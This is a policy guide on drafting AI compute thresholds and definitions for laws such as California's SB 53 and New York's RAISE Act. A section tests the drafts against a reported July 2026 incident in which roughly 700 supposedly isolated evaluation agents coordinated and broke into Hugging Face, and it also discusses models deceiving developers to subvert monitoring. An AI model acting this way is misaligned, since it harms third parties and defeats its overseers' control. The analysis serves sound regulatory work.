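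By contrast, the number of models close to the largest training run has stayed small. Epoch AI counts models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical median is three a year. Its median scenario projects 11 in 2030. A drafter who knows roughly how many models the agency can handle could work back from that number to a threshold.

### How researchers estimate efficiency gains

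To measure g, a researcher needs the release date, capability and training compute of many models. The training compute figure is often missing. Capability is also hard to track over time, because models soon reach the top score on any one test.

Early work used a single fixed target, such as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. For language models, the usual reference is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho himself now calls clearly false. Better-funded developers may have had both more compute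 and better methods, in which case the data can't be used to tell which produced the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. If that applies to the whole 22,000-fold gain found in the 2024 paper, the yearly factor falls only from about 2.5 to 2.

Other figures are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 from the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Both are weak confirmation, but they make 3 a sensible low case.

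Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the problem of short-lived tests by combining 38 of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to place all the models on one scale of capability and all the tests on a matching scale of difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. They then described the capability C of a model trained with F operations as

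C = k × ln(F) + b,

where k is the amount by which capability rises with compute and b stands for the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama. These models share a training recipe, so better methods don't distort the comparison. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is roughly 6, which became their central estimate.

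But k is in the exponent, so small differences in it change the result a lot. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not explain why. Their estimates range from 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as was *The Closing Window*. For each of several capability levels, the researcher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted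 most is about 60-fold. For the following year, the researcher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

This method measures how much compute a later developer needs to reproduce an existing capability, which is what matters for a constant-capability threshold. But each line is based on only a few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review Ho wrote in early 2026, gives an example of how this can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for twelve months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and he warned that his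 guess might change from one day to the next.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at a factor of about 1.6 a year if training data and model size stay the same. At that rate, the 10^26 threshold would have fallen only to about 2 × 10^25 after 3.1 years. This estimate conflicts less with the higher ones than it appears to, because it deliberately excludes gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the improvement.

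A regulator has little reason to leave out gains from better training data, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous whether its developer improved the algorithm or bought better training examples. The 2024 figure of 3 is probably also too low for this purpose, since it covers only pretraining, not the reasoning training that produced much of the recent progress. The estimate of 60 depends too much on a few steep lines and one person's weights. A drafter could reasonably calculate with 6 and show the results for 3 and 16 alongside, so a sponsor can see how uncertain the number is.

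### Why long extrapolation is unsafe

Small disagreements about g compound into large differences in the threshold. The highest estimate in the table is 20 times the lowest, so the resulting thresholds differ by a factor of 20 after one year and about 11,000 after 3.1 years. By then, the drafter's choice of source affects the law more than any policy decision.

The rate also changes. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Some of that acceleration came from additional compute, but anyone who had extended the trend in September 2024 would still have underestimated the following year's progress.

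Recalculation is also difficult because efficiency gains may depend on how much compute a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports training experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's review, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at a scale of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Most of the total gain in the study came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both increase efficiency more in larger training runs.

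If this pattern holds for recent methods, dividing by g^t lowers the threshold too far, because a rate measured on the largest models would overstate the gains available to someone with a thousandth of their compute. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to estimate gains for models at 10^23 FLOP. They also did not measure improvements in data or post-training. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the rate is constant, but it is a poor source for a replacement rate.

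A plausibility check catches the worst results. When OpenAI developed GPT-3, its models could barely add or subtract until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At a 60-fold gain each year, a model trained today with 3 × 10^20 FLOP, one-seventieth of that amount, would match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Methods have improved a lot since GPT-3, but a drafter should want to see such a model before writing 3 × 10^20 FLOP into a bill.

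Starting again from a recent model is safer than continuing to divide an old number. Suppose evaluators had found the capability in question in a model released in December 2025 and trained with 10^26 FLOP. One year later, the calculation gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a gain of 3 and 2 × 10^24 at a gain of 60. This range is still wide, but it is hundreds of times narrower than after 3.1 years. Using a recent model also ties the threshold to a known capability. Nobody had built a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so nobody knows exactly which capability the original threshold was supposed to represent. The drafter only needs the reference model's name, estimated training compute and release date.

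### How soon a threshold needs recalculating

The same arithmetic shows how long a constant-capability threshold stays within the tolerable error in the audit ledger. After t years without a change, the threshold is too high by a factor of g^t. If the ledger allows an error of a factor E, the time runs out when g^t = E. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln E ÷ ln g.

For example, with a tolerance of 3 and a gain of 6 a year, t is 1.10 ÷ 1.79, or 0.61 years.

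| Yearly gain (g) | Wrong by a factor of 2 after | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 5 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 16 | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months |

If g is 6 a year, a threshold with a tolerance of 3 must be recalculated about every seven months, more often than the yearly review in CAIP's bill. Some drafters will prefer to put the formula in the bill so that the number adjusts automatically, but then any error in g is also written into law.

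The elapsed time starts on the date the number was last correct, which may be long before anyone wrote the draft. A June 2026 bill that copied the 10^26 threshold unchanged was already 2.6 years out of date when it appeared. At a sixfold gain per year, its threshold was about 100 times too high to correspond to the 2023 level of capability.

For a frontier threshold, g is the yearly growth of the largest training run, and E is the margin above the largest known model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. At that rate, a fivefold margin lasts 14 months. The 2.5 × 10^27 figure uses a September 2025 estimate, so a developer would reach it around the end of 2026 on that trend. The figure may last somewhat longer, since Ho observed in early 2026 that models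 had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Public estimates can't settle how long it will last, so a sponsor who wants a frontier-only threshold should ask the leading developers how large their current training runs are before choosing a number.

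## Checking definitions against new uses of models and new companies

A threshold with the right number still fails if its definitions don't fit what developers do. California's SB 53, for example, requires a public report when a developer "deploys" a model that it "trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. But a developer can make a smaller model more capable without more training by letting it reason for longer, or use a new model only inside the company without deploying it. A drafter can find such gaps by applying each definition, word by word, to a list of real systems and companies.

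### How to run the test

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven models that counted as frontier in May 2026. Some of the models already have successors, but their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek) are still a good start for a list of test cases. Most are easy cases, because almost any definition covers them. The list also needs a distilled model, a product that one company builds on another's model, a well-funded laboratory with no sales, a foreign developer that publishes its weights, and a model that has changed owners. It should also include a bank that trains a few models of its own, to test whether the definition is too broad.

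1. Before rereading the definition, write down whether the law should cover each entry, and for which duty. Afterwards it is too easy to decide that the definition got it right.
2. Apply the definition literally and note the word that decides each case.
3. Record each entry as correct, wrongly included, wrongly left out or unknown.
4. Repair the deciding words and run the whole list again, since a repair for one entry often changes the result for another.

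A definition that wrongly covers a company can sometimes be fixed without raising the threshold, which would also release companies that belong under the law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments by two authors at the Institute for Law & AI, recommends carve-outs for particular groups, lighter duties for some of them, separate definitions for separate duties, and a procedure for companies to apply for an exemption. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, exempts universities that do academic research on AI, whatever the size of their models.

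The result of a check can be "unknown", because developers often keep their training compute secret. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to ask when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure and whether anyone outside the company can check it. Citing earlier experience with an AI rule in New York, they warn that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

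### Words that fail when the use changes

*Beyond Training* cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more compute when running it. Only the last needs no further training, so no way of counting training compute will include it.

The simplest repair keeps training compute as the trigger and changes what the developer has to test: "The developer shall test the model at the highest level of inference compute that it uses itself or offers to any customer." The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE bill as the legislature passed it, had a similar provision. It required developers to consider, in their testing procedures, whether someone could run the model with more computing resources in a way that raised the risk of critical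 harm. The March 2026 amendments dropped that language. To cover models below the training compute threshold, a draft also needs a second route into the definition, such as "or performs as well as such a model on the designated tests, at any level of inference compute that the developer offers." How well that wording works depends on the quality of the tests.

Under the statute, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the original training run still counts after a developer shrinks its own frontier model by deleting parameters, so the smaller version probably remains covered. A distilled model learns from a larger model, but nothing in the definition adds the larger model's training compute to the distilled model's total.

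The 2025 New York text covered distillation, which it defined as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This definition was too narrow, because a developer might instead use reinforcement learning with the larger model as the grader, or train a new model of the same size. Better wording would leave out the technique: "A model that a developer derives from a covered model's parameters or outputs, by any method, is also covered if it retains the capability described in section X."

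Some duties may not need to apply separately to each derived model. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that one set of paperwork can cover several similar models, while rules meant to prevent a particular use or danger may have to extend to derived models to work at all. This division seems right. A laboratory that sells one model in five sizes shouldn't have to write five safety frameworks, but it should check whether the smallest version will still help someone make a weapon.

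**"Model" and agents that use tools.** An AI agent is a model inside software that lets it carry out tasks, for example by running programs or using a web browser. Under SB 53, harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software counts unless the model did not materially contribute to it. Sexton therefore goes too far, in the case of SB 53, in arguing that rules about models won't cover products such as OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and the open-source OpenClaw because these are systems and not frontier models. Sexton is right about an agent that runs on a smaller model, which SB 53 does not cover at all.

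Even when a law covers a model, it may be unclear whether adding new tools to that model requires a new report. SB 53 requires one when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version," but large developers decide for themselves what that means. The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, including a new feature, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. That definition would cover an important new tool. Unfortunately, the draft also uses the term to explain how to count training compute, even though a new feature may require no training.

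A draft could define a "covered system" as "a covered model together with the software, tools and permissions through which it acts." It could then require the developer to repeat the risk assessment before giving that system a new way to act on computers, accounts or equipment outside the company.

In the 2025 New York text, one kind of safety incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user." This wording works for a chatbot with one person at the keyboard, but if one agent gives instructions to another, it is unclear whether the first agent is a user. A developer could argue that the second agent only did what a user asked. A repaired definition of "user" might read: "A user is a person or an organisation. An instruction from one AI system to another is a user's request only if a person authorised it."

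The article "a" can also make a definition too narrow. SB 53 counts damage from "a single incident involving a frontier model." Suppose 100 copies of a model each break into a different company and cause $20 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, twice the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, but each break-in falls far below that threshold. The federal draft avoids this problem by leaving out the words "single incident." Another solution is to add a sentence: "Related conduct by several models, or by several copies of one model, counts as one incident."

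Drafts that use the word "release," or define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, leave out a developer's own use. The 2025 New York text counted that use as deployment, except for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. But defining "deploy" to cover every use would make some deadlines impossible to meet. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish the results of its risk assessments before or at the time of deployment. If the first internal test counted as deployment, the results would be due before the test had produced them.

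It is better to leave the definition of "deploy" unchanged and tie each duty to a stage of development: "The duties to secure the model and to report incidents apply from the day training begins, whether or not the developer has released the model."

### The July 2026 incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

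This case is hard for drafts that focus on a model's release, because the developer was testing the models and had not offered them to anyone in that setting. Only SB 53 was in force at the time. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the federal text was a discussion draft. The comparison assumes that all three applied, that the agents ran on a model above 10^26 FLOP, and that the attack injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage.

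None of the duties that depend on deployment would have applied, because all the texts exclude evaluation from their definitions of "deploy." SB 53 and the federal draft exclude it even when the developer gives the model to an outside evaluator. OpenAI would not have had to issue a transparency report for a model at this stage.

Other duties in SB 53 do apply to how a company uses its models internally. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same provisions. Neither law defines "internal use." A company that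 runs a model in its own evaluation is using it internally in the ordinary sense, but its lawyer could point out that the definition of "deploy" treats evaluation separately. A draft should add the words "including testing and evaluation."

These duties also give the developer a lot of discretion. The law requires a company to describe how it approaches the risk, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would comply.

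Incident reporting is where the texts differ most. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

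On the assumptions above, only the clause on deception could apply. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of those. Whether the clause applies therefore depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or did things that OpenAI had not noticed, and the statute has no test for telling the difference. A company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The amended RAISE Act has the same four categories and the same problem.

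The 2025 New York text handles the case better. It covers unrequested autonomous behaviour and the critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A break-in at another company by hundreds of agents very probably does. The duty to report such incidents didn't depend on deployment either. The federal draft would also have covered the break-in, since it counts any loss of control and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, with no requirement of injury. (The federal bills have changed since.)

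The deadlines differ too. Counting from July 20, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23 under either version of the act. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, if the incident was reportable.

California legislators added the injury requirement on purpose. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments to SB 53 that narrowed some incident categories to those that actually result in harm. Starting narrow was reasonable. Bommasani and colleagues had advised it because reporting systems in other fields have collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. The federal draft could have the same problem because, read literally, a "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" happens whenever someone talks a chatbot into answering a question it should refuse.

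The July incident suggests that California went too far in the other direction, because a system that requires reports only after injuries can't give early warning. A middle course would be to add one category: "an event in which a covered model gains access to a computer system without the permission of the system's owner, during testing or otherwise, whether or not harm results." This covers the break-in and leaves out the chatbot. A drafter should still test it on a year of minor incidents, if a developer will share them, to see how many reports it would produce.

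### What New York's March 2026 amendments removed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

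The amendments removed the $100 million compute-cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. They also changed which developers have the main duties. The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The amended act reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that legislators first chose compute spending because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue.

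Suppose that an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. At that price, the $100 million floor excluded no model above the compute threshold. If the price of computation had fallen by a third, though, a model slightly above 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the definition. Removing the floor kept it from excluding larger and larger models as computing became cheaper.

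The loss of the distillation clause is more serious, although the clause covered fewer models than it appeared to. It covered a distilled model only if the compute for that model cost more than $5 million, which buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the same price per FLOP. A capable distilled model that took 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $1.4 million and would not have been covered. The bill's duties also applied only to "large developers," which had to have spent over $100 million on frontier models. A startup that spent $20 million distilling another company's model would have owned a frontier model under the bill but had no duties. In practice, the clause mainly covered the smaller models of the large laboratories, and the amendments removed those models from coverage.

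Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original definition of a large developer as including an additional test of $5 million spent on a single frontier model, but in the Senate's printed bill that figure appears only in the distillation clause. Law firms' summaries are a quick way to learn what has changed, but anyone testing a definition should use the official text.

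### Four tests of the 500 million dollar revenue floor

A revenue floor spares small companies paperwork they can't afford. An earlier amendment to SB 53 set the floor at $100 million to protect smaller startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law raised it to $500 million. Developers below the floor still have some duties if they train a frontier model.

A laboratory could raise several billion dollars and train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP before selling anything. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer but, with no revenue, not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it released the model, it would also have to publish the model's supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. But it would not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about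 risks from internal use, even though a laboratory with no customers might use its models only internally.

In New York the same laboratory would have to report incidents, but the act's civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Under the federal draft, the laboratory would have no transparency or incident reporting duties. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that these duties apply to all frontier developers, but a company must have more than $50 million in revenue to qualify as one.

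Timing makes this worse because all three texts use revenue from the preceding calendar year. If the laboratory started selling its model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would not become a large developer until January 2028.

A drafter can fix both faults by counting spending as well as revenue and shortening the delay: "A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million or spent more than $500 million on developing AI in any twelve consecutive months of the past two years." The spending figure needs its own row in the audit ledger.

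DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the usual example of a foreign developer that publishes its weights. Its revenue may well be below the floor, but no published figure shows whether it is. Even if DeepSeek met the definition, an American state would find it hard to collect a penalty. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside California.

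Lowering the revenue floor would do little here. If the drafter wants coverage, the duty has to fall on someone the state can enforce it against, such as a cloud company that sells access to the model: "A person who offers a covered model to customers in this state has the developer's reporting duties if the developer has not filed a report." This would still not cover people who download the weights and run the model on their own machines. It might also discourage American companies from hosting harmless open models, so limiting the duty to incident reports and information the host has is safer.

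When a large company buys a laboratory, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act combine the revenue of both, because they count affiliates under direct or indirect control. The federal draft defines an affiliate as an entity that controls or is controlled by another "through an intermediary." Read literally, this omits a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A company with $10 billion in revenue could place its AI research in a subsidiary that earns $20 million, which would fall below even the $50 million floor. This looks like a drafting error, and adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" fixes it.

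The sale of a model without the company is harder to cover. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. A buyer who did neither may have no duties, while the seller keeps the legal status but can no longer control the model. The 2025 New York text transferred the duties to a buyer who acquired full intellectual property rights, but only if the seller kept none, so a seller could have prevented the transfer by keeping a small licence. The amended act instead requires large frontier developers to file a new disclosure statement when a model changes owners, but the buyer may not be one. To repair the definition, drafters could add "and any person who later acquires ownership of the model, even if the seller retains some rights."

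Suppose that a software company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, using less than 1% as much compute. The result seems to be a frontier model under SB 53, since the count includes the original training run. But the software company is not a frontier developer unless it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the law's threshold, and it has not. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York act covers them. The federal draft requires only that a frontier developer has "trained" a frontier model, so there is more room to argue that fine-tuning counts.

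The definition of "developer" should exclude most companies that adapt another developer's model, because a company that trains a model on its product catalogue adds no danger. It should include a few, such as a company that removes the original developer's safeguards. A compute threshold can't separate the two groups, because both use very little compute, so the definition has to refer to the modification's effect: "A person who modifies another developer's model has the duties of a developer if the modification removes a safeguard or substantially increases a capability described in section X."

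### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these repairs add words to definitions that are already long. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) instead proposes that the law apply to a company based on its characteristics, such as very large spending on AI research and development, rather than on whether one of its models has passed a compute threshold. The duties would cover how the company works as a whole, including its security and its internal use of AI.

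This approach deals well with several of the failures above. A company that the law covers remains covered when it distils a model, gives it tools or runs it only in a laboratory. A spending threshold also covers a rich laboratory that sells nothing, and it goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that generic developer-level thresholds are "generally undesirable" for AI at present, since small organisations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek showed. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. Such thresholds can also cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Arnold and Bernardo agree that compute, combined with other measures, is currently the better choice.

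The working group warned against customary measures that ignore the particular features of the AI industry. This applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than it might seem, because spending on AI development is not such a measure, and a bank with 50,000 employees and a small AI team would stay outside the threshold. SB 53 also avoids this problem, because its revenue floor applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. The DeepSeek objection still applies to both, since a developer could build a dangerous model while spending too little to meet the first threshold or earning too little to meet the second. California's legislators seem to have accepted this gap knowingly, since SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require further legislation.

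The table applies three definitions to five companies and the imaginary laboratory. It leaves out Google and Meta because their size makes them poor tests of a money threshold. Compute figures are the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, and costs use the chip price assumed above. Sherwood News (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Reuters (2026), citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The company rule uses an illustrative $500 million for easy comparison with the revenue floor.

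| Developer | SB 53 "large": over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | RAISE as passed in 2025: over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million compute cost | Company rule: over $500 million a year spent on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue met; compute of recent models unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Compute probably met (1.5 × 10^26); revenue met for 2027, 2025 figure unknown | Probably covered (about $210 million) | Unknown |
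| xAI | Compute met (4.6 × 10^26); revenue unknown | Covered (about $640 million) | Probably covered (one training run cost about $640 million) |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Imaginary laboratory (2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1 billion a year spent) | Not covered | Covered (about $280 million) | Covered |

OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly large frontier developers, but the table records only what an outsider could show from these figures, which is little under any of the definitions. Testing the choice between a revenue floor and a spending threshold on Mistral and DeepSeek requires numbers that only those companies have.

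A company rule wouldn't have settled the July incident either. It would have made clear that OpenAI had duties during an evaluation, but OpenAI's duty to report the break-in would still have depended on the definition of an incident. It is probably best to combine company rules with model rules. Security, internal use and incident reporting concern the organisation, so a company's spending is a sensible trigger for them. Testing before release concerns a particular model, so a compute threshold that includes derived models still works there as a first filter.

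Someone has to be able to check whichever trigger a drafter chooses. A short clause could require any company that trains a model above a low threshold, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, to confidentially report its training compute, revenue and AI spending each year. The companies already have these numbers for their own budgets, and the agency could fill in the table before it had to decide which companies the stricter rules should cover.

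## Writing numbers so that they can be adjusted

An agency that knows every developer's training compute still needs an up-to-date number to compare it with. An adjustable parameter is a number or list in a law that someone can change without re-enacting the law. While a draft is waiting to be used, its writers can change anything in it. After enactment, only the legislature can change the text, unless the law provides another way. Some ways of writing a number therefore help mainly before enactment, and others mainly after.

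To compare the versions, suppose a drafter wrote each one in October 2023 and a legislature takes it up, unedited, in December 2026. Three models released in between make good test cases because Epoch AI has published compute estimates for them: xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP), OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP), and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures are speculative. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the three models score 147, 150 and 148, against 126 for the first version of GPT-4. Since the three are about equally capable, a law aimed at capability should cover all of them or none, even though Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

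### Blanks and schedules

The simplest method is to leave the number in brackets for the sponsor: "'Covered model' means a model trained with more than [10^26] FLOP [sponsor: replace with the compute now needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2023]." The sponsor's staff have to calculate the number in the week they introduce the bill. If efficiency improves sixfold per year, they would write 4 × 10^23, and the law would cover all three test models. But a hurried sponsor might just delete the brackets and the note, and even a correct number is fixed once the bill passes.

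Something similar happened to the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to keep updating them, and that 10^26 was a placeholder that applied until the department did so. (The placeholder was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.) California's SB 53 copied the 10^26 threshold but, as Maldonado notes, requires only an annual reassessment.

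A schedule is a list at the end of the text that holds the numbers. The definition can then read, "'Covered model' means a model trained with more than the amount of compute stated in Schedule 1." The draft's maintainer updates the schedule before enactment, and whoever the law names updates it afterwards. Other laws already use such lists. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, an American law on chemicals, a substance counts as new if it is not on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. The EU's AI Act has an annex with seven criteria for judging a model's capabilities.

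A schedule makes a number easy to find but doesn't update it. If nobody edits the schedule, it still contains 10^26 in December 2026, and the law covers only Grok 4. An American drafter also has to add a sentence saying who may amend the schedule, because otherwise it is as hard to change as the rest of the statute.

Drafters also tend to move too little into the schedule. The final version of California's SB 1047 let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but it fixed the accompanying $100 million cost floor in the bill text, so only a new statute could have changed it. Sometimes the unit goes out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. The Clinton administration raised the number repeatedly, but eventually the measure stopped making sense, and for several years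 the controls were "ineffective at best," according to *Legal Considerations*. A schedule should therefore contain the unit and the counting rule as well as the value.

### Indexing to a published series

An index changes the number without a new decision by the legislature or an agency: "The threshold is 10^26 FLOP on October 30, 2023, and falls each year by the efficiency gain that [named institute] last reported." Because the clause counts from 2023 and not from enactment, the threshold keeps adjusting while the draft is waiting to be used.

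Indexing suits money because governments regularly publish price indexes using a settled method, whereas efficiency estimates come from separate papers that use different methods. A court could read even the specimen clause in two ways. If each year uses the latest estimate available that year, the factor is 3 for about two years and 6 after that, and the threshold in December 2026 is about 1.5 × 10^24. If the newest estimate applies to the whole period, the threshold is 4 × 10^23, about a quarter as high. The clause should therefore include a worked example.

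Epoch's Capabilities Index is published regularly, so a drafter could tie a number directly to capability instead of to compute. But the scores change between editions. GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 points in Epoch AI's table of the leading models and 159.4 in its comparison of open and closed ones. That difference equals nearly two months of progress at the rate the top score rose between August 2025 and April 2026. It is safer to name a reference model and compare another model's score with it in the same edition than to write a number of points into law. The drafter also needs to name the exact version, since the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores four points below the March version.

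An overall score also may not reflect the capability a law covers. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A law about cyberattacks needs a narrower series. Whichever series it uses, the law must specify what happens if the publisher stops updating it.

### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

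A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. For example, a draft could say, "'Covered model' means a model trained with at least one tenth of the compute of the largest training run completed before the current quarter began." In October 2023 the largest known model was GPT-4, so the threshold would have been 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a similar rule that fixes the reference run for three months at a time.

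Setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest run is attractive because it would keep the agency's workload steady. The paper's median forecast is that a one-tenth threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 35. With a threshold of about a third, the median falls to 6 to 8. By contrast, the median forecast for the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 rises from 24 at the end of 2026 to 81 at the end of 2028.

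How many models come close to the largest training run depends on that run's share of all the compute spent training released models that year. The researchers assumed a share of between 5% and 50%. At most two developers could train a model of that size if the share were 50%, and at most twenty if it were 5%. When the researchers tested their method on past years, the actual counts (7, 19, 16 and 11 for 2020 to 2023) all fell within the 90% intervals, though the median estimate for 2021 was only 9. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 such models to 56. An agency could reasonably plan for 15 a year but should be able to borrow enough staff to handle 35.

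The workload stays steady only while the largest run keeps growing. For 2024, the researchers set the largest run at only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and their median was 31 models because smaller developers had time to catch up.

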